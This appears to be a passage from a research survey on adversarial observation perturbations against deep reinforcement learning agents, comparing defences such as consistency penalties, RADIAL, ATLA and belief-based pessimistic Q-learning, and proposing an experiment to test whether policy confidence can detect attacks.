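| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. In this example, no policy is best in all three states. Tossing a coin beats every deterministic policy in state 1, but always staying is better in states 2 and 3. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must never move while in those states. If it ever moves on seeing state 1, the adversary can show it state 1 when it is really in state 2 or 3, reducing its reward. The agent can prevent this by never moving, but then it earns nothing from state 1.

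This result covers policies that use only the current observation, so a policy with a memory might do better.

### How much return can inconsistency cost?

The coin-tossing policy loses nothing to the adversary because it acts the same way whatever it sees. Zhang and colleagues extended this idea to policies that change their behaviour only slightly under attack. They measure the change by the total variation distance, which for a finite set of actions is

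D(s, ŝ) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π(a|ŝ)|

This is half the difference that visual foresight measures, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If noise changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, D is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for any starting state,

loss of return ≤ 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R_max · D_max

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute size and D_max is the largest D over all states and permitted perturbations. The proof treats the attacked agent as a second policy and applies an existing bound on how far the returns of two similar policies can differ.

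The constant is very large for typical discount factors. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is 19,802, while the agent's return can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if noise changes the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point in every state. For a DQN agent, which always takes its top-ranked action, D is either 0 or 1. If noise can change its action in even one state, however unimportant, D is 1 and the bound is uninformative. The bound is a reason to train for consistency, but it can't be used to certify the trained agents.

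### Turning the bound into a penalty

Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for inconsistency to the usual training objective. Total variation is awkward to compute for PPO agents with continuous actions, so they used the KL divergence, which limits it. For one action with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ, the penalty at each visited state is

max over ŝ in B(s) of ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )² / 2σ²

If noise can shift the mean by 0.2, the penalty is 0.08 when σ is 0.5 and 2 when σ is 0.1. The penalty for the same shift is therefore larger when the policy is more confident, in the sense of having a narrower Gaussian. But Zhang and colleagues used one σ for all states, so the penalty only rewards consistency and can't give extra weight to states where the agent is unusually sure.

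For DQN, the penalty is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c }

where a\* is the agent's preferred action at the true state. The penalty falls until a\* leads every other action by at least c at every permitted observation, and then stops falling. This does use the gap between Q-values, but it requires the same small gap c everywhere, whether a wrong action would cost a point or nothing at all. It also treats a\* as the correct label, so where the agent's preference is mistaken, the penalty makes the mistake harder to dislodge.

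Both penalties require a search for the worst observation. Zhang and colleagues used either gradient-based searches or guaranteed bounds on the network's output, like those in CARRL. The table gives average scores for agents trained with the bounds. The attacked scores for the three simulated bodies are the lowest from five attacks, and those for the three Atari games come from a ten-step PGD attack.

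| Task | Budget | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,401 | 4,690 |
| Pong | 0.004 | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 0.004 | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 0.004 | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

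In Pong, the bounds also proved that no perturbation within the budget could change any action in the test games, so the return was guaranteed. The improvement in Hopper was much smaller. A learned adversary later reduced the Hopper agent's score to 1,076, not far above the ordinary agent's 636.

### Beyond the training budget

The Atari agents were trained against changes of up to one brightness step (1/255) per pixel, and the penalty applies only within that budget. Tekgul and colleagues tested two of the agents with larger perturbations. In Pong, the agent still won every point at a budget of 0.01, about two and a half times the training budget, but at 0.02 its average score fell to −14.6 under FGSM and to between −20.5 and −21 under the universal attacks.

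The Freeway agent seemed to cope better. It scored 30 without an attack, compared with 34 for the ordinary agent, and still scored about 30 at 0.01 and 0.02. At 0.05 it scored about 21 under every attack. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) observed another robustly trained agent that scored about 21 in Freeway by moving forwards whatever it saw. The agent that Tekgul and colleagues tested may have done the same.

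Sun and Zheng also report that the director-and-actor attack cut the score of a Freeway agent trained with the consistency penalty to 20.1, at a budget of only 1/255. Zhang and colleagues had certified every action of their Freeway agent at that budget, so no attack within it could have lowered that agent's score. Sun and Zheng probably tested a different trained agent or used different settings, which suggests that a certificate for one agent is weak evidence that another trained by the same method is robust.

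### Weighting mistakes by the agent's preference

A penalty can tolerate changes of action that do little harm. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, built this into a method called RADIAL. It computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on each action's Q-value across all permitted perturbations. If the ranges for two actions overlap, noise might reverse their order. For the chosen action a and each alternative y, the penalty is

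G · max( 0, U(y) − L(a) + G/2 ), where G = max( 0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y) )

Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 10 and noise can move any Q-value by up to 2. If the alternative has a Q-value of 9.9, the two ranges of possible values overlap almost completely, but the difference between the Q-values, G, is only 0.1, so the penalty is about 0.4. If the alternative has a Q-value of 5, the ranges are 1 apart, which is less than the required margin of 2.5, and the penalty is 7.5, about 19 times as large.

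RADIAL therefore uses the agent's confidence, measured by the gap in Q-values, to decide where consistency matters. Its A3C version weights the overlap by the difference in action probabilities. The PPO version has no such weight. It raises the lowest probability that noise could give to actions that turned out well, and lowers the highest probability that noise could give to actions that turned out badly. After training, agents from all three versions act without checking their confidence.

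The table compares RADIAL with Zhang and colleagues' consistency penalty, using DQN agents trained at a budget of 1/255 and attacked with PGD.

| Game | Training | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Consistency | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | Consistency | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
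| BankHeist | Consistency | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | Consistency | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

RADIAL did at least as well as consistency training under every attack and recovered most of the clean score that method had lost in Freeway. In Pong, bounds at 1/255 certified all the actions of the consistency-trained agent but only 89 per cent of the RADIAL agent's, yet only the RADIAL agent withstood attacks at 5/255. An agent therefore didn't need to keep every action fixed to score well. The two methods also differ in how they compute bounds and margins, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from weighting by preference.

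PGD is a weak test of these agents because it tries to change the action whether or not the new action is worse. In some of the experiments, a stronger attack raised the score. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore added a second test, which follows the agent through an episode and always takes the lowest-ranked action that the bounds don't rule out. At 1/255 in RoadRunner, the consistency-trained agent scored 44,300 under PGD but 0 on this second test, on which the RADIAL agent scored 45,770. The bounds may include actions that no real perturbation could cause, so 0 could be too pessimistic, but PGD alone isn't enough to show that the agent is safe.

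### Training against a learned adversary

A policy can also be vulnerable when nothing is wrong with its network, as in the grid world where each action was correct for the cell that the adversary reported. Penalising inconsistent output doesn't address this weakness directly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* proposes alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which repeats two steps:

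1. Keep the agent fixed and train the adversary to reduce the agent's return.
2. Keep the adversary fixed and train the agent to increase its return.

ATLA uses neither confidence nor consistency. The agent is free to change its action under attack, provided that it still earns a high return.

The same paper also gives the agent a memory, because earlier observations and actions can help reveal the true state. In the grid world, a controller with eight memory states almost eliminated the adversary's effect. For larger tasks, the paper uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next.

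The table gives scores without an attack, then scores under the most damaging of six types of attack. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Consistency penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
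| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA, memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory alone didn't help reliably. An LSTM agent trained without an adversary scored −886 in HalfCheetah under attack. Combining all three methods gave the best attacked score in every task, by a wide margin in Ant and HalfCheetah. That fits the view that an agent needs both a robust network and a policy that allows for false observations. The combination requires training a second network alongside the agent, which Sun and Zheng think takes too much computation for large problems such as Atari games with raw pixels.

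### Adjusting the attack to the danger

ATLA gives its adversary the same budget everywhere. *Reward-Preserving Attacks* argues that a fixed budget is often too weak to teach the agent anything or too strong for it to learn. For example, severe noise that the agent can recover from in open ground can make crossing a narrow bridge virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. Other methods limit how an attack varies over time or control when it strikes, but the paper argues that they don't adjust it to the danger of the current situation.

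Its solution is to limit what an attack may take away. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action, the best policy adapted to it can still achieve

Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α( Q_clean − Q_worst )

Q_clean is the best value possible without an attack, and Q_worst is the best value possible under the strongest attack. If Q_clean is 10, Q_worst is 2 and α is 0.25, the attack must still allow a value of at least 4. A separate critic estimates the return the agent would get under attacks of different sizes, and the training method uses these estimates to choose the attack size at each step.

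The paper reports that, for intermediate values of α, agents trained this way coped with a wide range of perturbation sizes and kept their normal performance. They outperformed agents trained with fixed or randomly chosen sizes. The method measures danger by estimated returns, not by the agent's confidence in its action. It also weakens the attack in the most dangerous states, where a real attacker would prefer to strike. The agent learns more from an attack it can survive, but training on such attacks doesn't guarantee that it will withstand stronger ones in those states.

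### Working out the true state

Sun and Zheng have the agent keep track of which true states could lie behind its observations. The method repeats four steps:

1. List every state within the perturbation budget of the observation.
2. Remove any that the agent couldn't have reached from the previous list with its last action.
3. For each action, find the lowest Q-value among the remaining states, and take the action for which this value is highest.
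4. Work out which states that action could lead to from each state on the list.

For example, suppose a robot in a corridor gets a sensor reading of cell 5, and the reading could be off by one cell. The robot may be in cell 4, 5 or 6. It moves one cell to the right, so it must now be in 5, 6 or 7. If the second reading is also cell 5, only 5 and 6 fit both readings.

The third step resembles CARRL, but Sun and Zheng also use it in training, and the list of possible states is usually shorter. The method deals with uncertainty about the agent's position, which is different from confidence in an action. An agent may be unsure of its position and still know that one action is best in every possible cell. It may also know exactly where it is and have two equally good actions.

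Listing every possible state is impractical for images. For Atari games, Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, to produce several cleaned versions of each frame. The method relies on noise usually turning a frame into one the game could never display. Their agent, trained with a budget of only 1/255, scored 19.7 in Pong under a PGD attack with a budget of 15/255, compared with 19.9 without an attack. An agent trained with the consistency penalty scored −20.8 under the same attack.

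Most of this protection came from cleaning the images. Against the director-and-actor attack in Pong, an ordinary DQN agent with only the diffusion model added scored 18.8, and the full method scored 19.3. The worst-case rule alone scored −21. In a continuous grid world, the method needed both the worst-case rule and the belief about the true state. Under attack, it scored 176 with both, 46 without the rule and −71 without the belief.

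Sun and Zheng left open how well an attacker could exploit the agent's belief. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested this on a five-by-five grid. The agent's average return was −159 against attackers that couldn't see the belief and −435 against attackers that could. Its average return was lowest, −687, when nobody attacked.

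### Is it the training or the way the agent acts?

Venkatesh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the worst-case rule makes the learned Q-values more robust, or helps only when the agent uses it to act. They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. Both collected data under attack using the worst-case rule, but only one also used that rule to update the Q-values. After training, the agents acted either greedily, by taking the action with the highest Q-value, or by the worst-case rule.

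On the small grid, the agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching gold and loses 10 for hitting a bomb. An adversary can report a neighbouring cell. The table gives average returns over 500 training runs. The last column averages each run's lowest return across 21 learned attackers and play without an attack.

| Q-value updates | Way of acting | No attack | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
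| Ordinary training | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Worst-case | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Worst-case | Worst-case | −687 | −744 |
| Ordinary, with attacked data | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary, with attacked data | Worst-case | −732 | −848 |

Acting by the worst-case rule raised the lowest return with either set of Q-values, but even the best result, −687, is a failure. An agent with that return usually wanders without reaching the gold until the episode stops at 1,000 steps. The cells the agent might be near often include a bomb, so the rule makes it too cautious to finish even when nobody is attacking.

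The evidence from larger tasks is better. On a continuous version of the grid, agents that trained and acted by the worst-case rule averaged 3.7 without an attack and 2.0 under an attack matched to their rule, compared with 4.1 and −20.8 for ordinary agents. In Cartpole, Venkatesh and colleagues added the worst-case rule to ordinary networks without further training. The agents kept the maximum score of 500 under both random noise and a search for harmful perturbations. They scored about 291 and 300, respectively, when they acted greedily with the same networks.

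In these experiments, most of the robustness came from how the agent chose its actions, so training can't replace the extra computation at each step. The worst-case rule made decisions 2.3 to 34 times slower. To reduce the delay, Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the rule only when the agent has many possible states to consider or a small gap between its top two actions. That would make confidence part of the defence, but they haven't tested it. A check based on the gap alone could fail if the attacker made the agent strongly prefer a wrong action.

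### The cost when nobody attacks

Robust training often lowers an agent's normal score, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how common attacks are. In HalfCheetah, the consistency penalty cut the clean score from 7,117 to 3,632 but raised the attacked score from −660 to 3,028. If a share p of episodes came under the strongest attack, the two agents would have the same average score when

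7,117(1 − p) − 660p = 3,632(1 − p) + 3,028p

This gives p of about 0.49, so the ordinary agent would do better on average unless nearly half of all episodes were attacked. For the agent trained with ATLA, a memory and the penalty, the break-even share is about 15 per cent. Averages are a poor guide if a single failure could be disastrous, as with a vehicle.

Training an agent to resist noise doesn't always lower its clean score. Zhang and colleagues' penalty raised the clean score in Humanoid by about a fifth. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested PPO agents on games with computer-generated levels. In CoinRun, RADIAL reduced the clean score from 8.31 to 7.12 when the test included levels the agent had trained on, but scores on the full range of levels were almost equal, at 6.65 for ordinary training and 6.66 for RADIAL. The ordinary agent's advantage in the first test may have come partly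 from memorising details of its training levels. On the full range, PGD with a budget of 5/255 cut the ordinary agent's score to 3.36, while the RADIAL agent still scored 6.67.

Training a policy to resist small pixel changes may also make it less resistant to other changes. Korkmaz found that adversarially trained policies can be more sensitive than ordinary ones to changes such as a shift in brightness and contrast. A person can easily notice such a shift and still find the game easy to play, but it may change every pixel by far more than the limit used in training. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only perturbations within a fixed norm and doesn't address changes in the environment itself.

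## Does the classifier argument for confidence carry over to an agent, and has anyone tested it?

The case that Wu and colleagues made for using a classifier's confidence as a defence rests on four premises:

1. Every input has one right answer.
2. Adversarial training makes the network confident in that answer at every permitted perturbation.
3. Wrong answers near real data have low confidence.
4. The defender can reject a doubtful input, or replace it with a more confident neighbour.

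None of them holds for an agent in an MDP without some change.

### Is there one right action?

An image of a 7 has one correct label, but an agent often has several equally good actions. In Pong, two different actions move the paddle up. A policy that strongly favours moving up may split its probability evenly between them, so its largest action probability is only about 0.5. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would reject the observation, even though the policy clearly favours one direction.

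Adding up the probabilities of all the actions that are nearly as good as the best one would fix this:

m(s) = Σ π(a|s), over actions a with Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a) ≤ h

Here a\* is the best action and h is the largest loss the defender will tolerate. In the Pong example, m is close to 1. But the agent has to compute these Q-values from an observation that the attacker may have changed, so a perturbation could make a harmful action look acceptable.

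The proof about adversarial training also needs a label for every training input. One way to get labels is to use the actions of an agent that already plays well. Zhang and colleagues compared their consistency penalty with a method by Fischer and colleagues, which trains a second network to predict a DQN agent's actions under attack. The second network scored 19.7 in Pong without an attack and 18.1 under a four-step PGD attack. In BankHeist, it scored only 239 without an attack, while Zhang and colleagues' ordinary DQN agent scored 1,308. Copying may not explain the whole difference, because Fischer and colleagues may have copied a weaker agent.

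With labels of this kind, the proof applies to the copy, but it limits errors per state, not per episode. If the average worst-case loss is 0.5, the bound allows about 11 per cent of inputs to have a nearby point that the copy gets wrong with a confidence of 0.99. That is about 11 steps in an episode of 100, and an attacker may need only one. To lower the limit to one step in 100, training would have to reduce the average loss to about 0.046.

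The bound also averages over the states that the agent visits in training. If an attack makes some states up to k times as common, the bound on errors becomes k times as high. The bound does not limit errors in states that never came up in training.

### Does robust training make an agent more confident?

Adversarial training rewards a classifier for being confident in the right label. The consistency penalty for PPO agents doesn't reward confidence, since a policy that picks actions uniformly at random in every state incurs no penalty.

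Rewards normally prevent this, but only where the choice of action matters. Suppose one of two actions is better by g, and training subtracts κ times the total variation distance from the reward. If a policy picks the better action 90 per cent of the time but noise can reduce this to 10 per cent, its penalty is 0.8κ. A policy that always picks each action half the time has no penalty and earns 0.4g less than the first policy when nobody attacks, so it scores better whenever g is less than 2κ.

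Training of this kind could therefore flatten the policy where little is at stake and keep it decisive where a lot is. Confidence would then be a better guide to the stakes, but low confidence would also be normal in many clean states, which would make it a poor sign of an attack.

The penalty for DQN agents doesn't have this loophole, because it requires the preferred action's Q-value to exceed the others by a margin, which tied Q-values can't do. This penalty is the closest agent training comes to the second premise, although the preferred action may be wrong.

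### How confident are wrong actions?

Wu and colleagues tested the third premise by searching for confident errors around 300 images. Researchers could run the same test on a policy if they changed the definition of an error. Call an action harmful in state s if its Q-value there is at least h below the best action's. The policy's confident actions are well separated if

Pr over s [ some ŝ in B(s) has π(a|ŝ) ≥ p for a harmful action a ] ≤ q

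where B(s) is again the set of permitted observations. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.05, an attacker can produce a confident, harmful action in at most 5 per cent of states. This definition ignores ties and changes of action that cost almost nothing.

Ordinary training gives little reason to expect a small q. Sedlmeier and colleagues reasoned that entropy must fall in the states an agent meets during training, because good play usually isn't random, and in CoinRun it did fall. But their detector works only if entropy also stays higher in unfamiliar states. Nothing in the usual training objective ensures this, which may be why the detector performed poorly.

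Zou and colleagues found that their policy-gradient classifier had higher entropy under attack than even an adversarially trained network. This might suggest that reinforcement learning helps, but it may only be a result of the classifier's gradients being hard for PGD to use.

An attacker can also target an agent's confidence, as the entropy attack on Dreamer agents does. In a reaching task, Zhang, Tan and colleagues computed perturbations on one Dreamer agent with each of their five attacks, then tested them on the others. The attacks on entropy and on estimated return transferred best, so an attacker may be able to manipulate an agent's confidence without knowing its parameters. If the agent stops when its confidence is low, an attack that lowers confidence can reduce its reward without making it choose a wrong action.

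### Can an agent reject or replace an observation?

When a classifier rejects an image, a person can review it later. An agent's environment usually keeps changing, so waiting is an action and may be a bad one. An Atari agent that rejected clean observations as often as Wu and colleagues' classifier rejected clean images at a threshold of 0.90 would reject between one and two per second.

Some tasks do have a reasonable fallback. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) describes a driving agent that estimates Q-values with an ensemble, which is a group of separately trained networks. It rules out any action for which

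c(s, a) = (standard deviation of the networks' Q-values) / (their mean)

is above a threshold. It then takes the remaining action with the highest average Q-value, or a fallback action if none remains.

Unlike entropy, this measure doesn't rise just because two actions are equally good, but it depends on how far the Q-values are from zero. Estimates of 9, 10 and 11 give a ratio of about 0.08, while estimates of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 give about 1.6, although the networks' estimates are equally spread out in both cases. The threshold is meant to catch situations outside the training data, but an attacker could look for perturbations that mislead all the networks in the same way.

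Replacing a doubtful observation with a confident neighbour avoids the wait, but the neighbour may correspond to a different true state. This is a particular risk when the observation is a short list of measurements, because a small change to one of them often describes another real situation. Suppose a robot's sensor places an obstacle straight ahead, with a possible error of 10 centimetres either way. The policy would go left with a confidence of 0.95 if the obstacle were 10 centimetres to the right, and right with a confidence of 0.90 if it were 10 centimetres to the left. A search for the most confident neighbour always sends the robot left, though the reading gives no reason to think the obstacle is on the right.

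Sun and Zheng avoid this by keeping several possible states and choosing the action with the best worst case. Their image-cleaning step also works when the attacker's budget is unknown. The confident-neighbour search requires that budget, because it limits how far the search can safely go.

Images of two different scenes usually differ by far more than a tiny pixel budget allows, but an attacker without such a budget can swap one scene for another. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attack called SHIFT, which uses an image-generating model to replace the agent's observation with a different but realistic one. In one example, it removes a pedestrian from a car's camera view so that the car drives on. The agent has no reason to be unsure, because the new image clearly shows an empty crossing, and similar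 images would show one too.

SHIFT cut agents' returns by more than half in several environments and broke the best existing defences, including ones that clean images. The classifier argument was not meant to cover changes this large, but an attacker who controls a camera feed doesn't have to keep to a pixel budget.

### What can an agent use that a classifier can't?

A classifier judges each image separately, while an agent can use its earlier observations and actions to predict what should come next, as visual foresight does. A defence can then check whether the action distribution differs from the expected one, rather than whether confidence is low. This check can flag a confident choice and accept an uncertain one.

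Some agents already compute most of what this requires. A Dreamer agent predicts its next internal state from its previous state and action, then corrects the prediction using the new frame. Running the policy on both the predicted and the corrected state would give two action distributions to compare, and would not require a separate network to predict frames.

An agent with Q-values can also ignore doubt that costs nothing. If x̂ is the predicted observation and x is the actual one, the estimated loss from the change in the action distribution is

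loss = Σₐ [ π(a|x̂) − π(a|x) ] Q(x̂, a)

The Q-values come from the predicted observation because the attacker may have altered the actual one. The formula also handles duplicate actions correctly, since switching between two actions with the same Q-value adds nothing to the loss.

In a simplified game of Pong, the agent can move up, stay or move down. When the ball is far away, the Q-values of these moves are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, moving up has a Q-value of 0.5 and the other two moves have Q-values of −0.5. The table compares three signals in made-up cases. The distance is D, the measure that visual foresight uses.

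| Frame | Expected probabilities | Actual probabilities | Largest actual probability | Distance | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far, no attack | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball far, attack | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.009 |
| Ball close, no attack | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball close, attack causes doubt | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
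| Ball close, attack causes a confident error | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.88 | 0.94 |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 would raise a false alarm in the first row and miss the most damaging attack, in the last row. The distance detects all three attacks, but it is slightly larger for the harmless attack in the second row than for the harmful one in the fourth. A threshold of 0.1 on the estimated loss would raise an alarm only in the last two rows, where the attack is likely to make the agent lose a point.

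The accuracy of the estimated loss depends on the prediction and the Q-values. Some training methods distort the Q-values on purpose. The method in *Increasing the Action Gap* lowers the values of inferior actions without changing which policies are best, so the estimated loss would be too high for an agent trained this way. Small losses can also add up. If the attack in the second row continued for 60 frames, or four seconds, the estimates would total about 0.5. The true loss could be higher, because Q-values are calculated as if play were normal after the current step. A defence would therefore need to add up recent losses as well as check each one.

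A more basic limit is that an attacker can make the history look normal too. One version of SHIFT shows the agent a consistent but imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing. Franzmeyer and colleagues define a "perfect illusory attack" as one that leaves the probability distribution of the agent's observations and actions unchanged.

Their example is a task with a single decision and two possible starting states. The first state occurs a third of the time and the second two-thirds. The attacker always reports the second state when the true state is the first, and reports the first state half the time when the true state is the second. The agent still sees each state as often as usual, but its expected return falls from 1 to 1/6. An attacker that didn't need to avoid detection could reduce it to 0.

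The agent computes its confidence from what it has observed, so under a perfect illusory attack its confidence also follows the usual distribution. The agent therefore cannot detect the attack by applying a threshold to its confidence or comparing it with earlier steps, unless it has another source of information. Such attacks depend on randomness in the environment, and a small perturbation budget may not be enough to make one state look like another.

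### What have researchers tested?

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that used a confidence threshold to reject observations from an attacked MDP policy or applied a confident-neighbour search to one. Someone may have published a test of either method elsewhere or described it in different terms.

The table shows which related uses researchers have tested and where. "Confidence level" includes the difference between an agent's largest and smallest action probabilities, and "margin" means a difference between Q-values.

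| Measure | Timing an attack | Detecting an attack | Certifying a policy | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | Lin and colleagues: Atari | None found | Mu and colleagues: teams of agents, using votes under noise | Oikarinen and colleagues: A3C agents on Atari |
| Change in action distribution | None found | Visual foresight and loss curvature: Atari | Zhang and colleagues: a bound on lost return, too loose to use | Zhang and colleagues: simulated bodies |
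| Margin | Kumar and colleagues: Cartpole and Pong | None found | CARRL: Cartpole; CROP: Atari and Cartpole | Oikarinen and colleagues: DQN agents on Atari |
| Entropy | None found | Sedlmeier and colleagues: new CoinRun levels, no attacker | None found | None found as a defence |

Tekgul and colleagues' detector, AD3, doesn't fit neatly into any row because it uses the actions that the agent takes and not their probabilities.

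Attackers have used the level of confidence more directly than defenders have. Xiong and colleagues call the general method a "vulnerability indicator", a rule for deciding from each observation whether to perturb it. The attacker can apply the rule to the clean observation, but a defender has to judge confidence from an observation that may already have been perturbed. Evidence that confidence helps in timing attacks therefore doesn't show that it helps in detecting them.

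Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test of a confidence threshold in *JevAdvBench*. They attacked language models that make single decisions, and 23.5 per cent of the decisions still above a threshold of 0.8 were wrong.

*Adversarial Robustness of AI Agents Acting in Probabilistic Environments*, by Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, has a similar title but addresses a different problem. Its adversary changes an MDP's transition probabilities, not the agent's observations, and looks for the smallest change that makes the agent violate a requirement it previously met, such as a minimum chance of reaching a goal.

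Oakley and colleagues' preliminary tool finds the changes to transition probabilities that most reduce the agent's chance of reaching the goal over two time steps, using small randomly generated MDPs. For example, if a route to the goal needs two moves that each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the agent completes it 81 per cent of the time. Lowering both probabilities by 10 percentage points reduces this to 64 per cent. The agent still sees the true state, so a fixed policy has the same action distribution in each state as before. Its confidence therefore doesn't directly show that the environment has changed, and Oakley and colleagues don't use confidence in their method.

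### What experiment would settle the question?

A useful test would give every defence the same trained policy and the same fallback, and vary only the signal that triggers the fallback. Otherwise, a good fallback could make a poor signal look effective. The table lists the signals to compare.

| Trigger for the fallback | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Never | How well the policy copes without help |
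| Random steps, as often as the other triggers | How much the fallback helps regardless of timing |
| Low largest probability, or high entropy | Whether the classifier argument carries over |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Whether another kind of uncertainty works better |
| Change from the expected action distribution | What the agent's history adds |
| Large estimated loss | What knowledge of the stakes adds |
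| Perfect knowledge of when the attacker strikes | The most that any trigger could achieve |

The ensemble is a strong alternative. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three uncertainty methods in environments with altered physics or corrupted images, and ensembles detected the changes best.

The confident-neighbour search needs a separate test because it replaces the observation instead of triggering a fallback. Researchers could compare it with moving to a random neighbour and with CARRL's worst-case rule.

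Both PPO and DQN agents should be tested, with and without robust training. The tasks should include Pong, where many errors do no harm, a driving task in which one error can cause a crash, and a task such as Hopper, where observations are short lists of measurements. Results vary a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 PPO agents for each setting in one of their comparisons. Precision also depends on the number of episodes. With 400 episodes, a measured success rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

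Random noise, FGSM and PGD would provide a baseline, but the decisive attacks are those that take the defence into account. Against a threshold θ on the largest action probability, the attacker should choose the observation x in B(s) that minimises

Σₐ π(a|x) Q(s, a), subject to maxₐ π(a|x) ≥ θ

This searches for the most harmful action distribution that the threshold would still accept. A second attack should trigger the fallback as often as possible. A third should train an adversary against the complete defended agent, so it can learn to plan ahead and keep the agent's history looking normal. An attacker targeting the confident-neighbour search would also have to compute or approximate gradients through it.

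Experience with simpler defences shows why this matters. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tried protecting Dreamer agents by compressing or smoothing each image. These defences recovered more return than adding random noise did when the attacker ignored them, but they also lost more of their benefit when the attacker took them into account. The same study measures recovery as

recovery = (defended return − attacked return) / (clean return − attacked return)

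A Pong agent that scores 21 without an attack, −21 under attack and 0 under attack with a defence has a recovery of 0.5. The experiment should also report the number of false alarms per episode and the return lost to them when nobody attacks.

Each trigger's threshold should be set so that the agent keeps the same share of its normal return, say 95 per cent. The main result would be the lowest return under any of the attacks. If low confidence does no better than random timing, the agent gains nothing from using it. If only the comparison with expected behaviour works, the benefit comes from the agent's predictions, and its confidence alone isn't enough.

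Researchers should first estimate q, the share of states in which an attacker can produce a confident, harmful action, for each agent. If the classifier argument carries over, a confidence threshold should help most for agents with a small q. Researchers could test this by comparing many separately trained agents.
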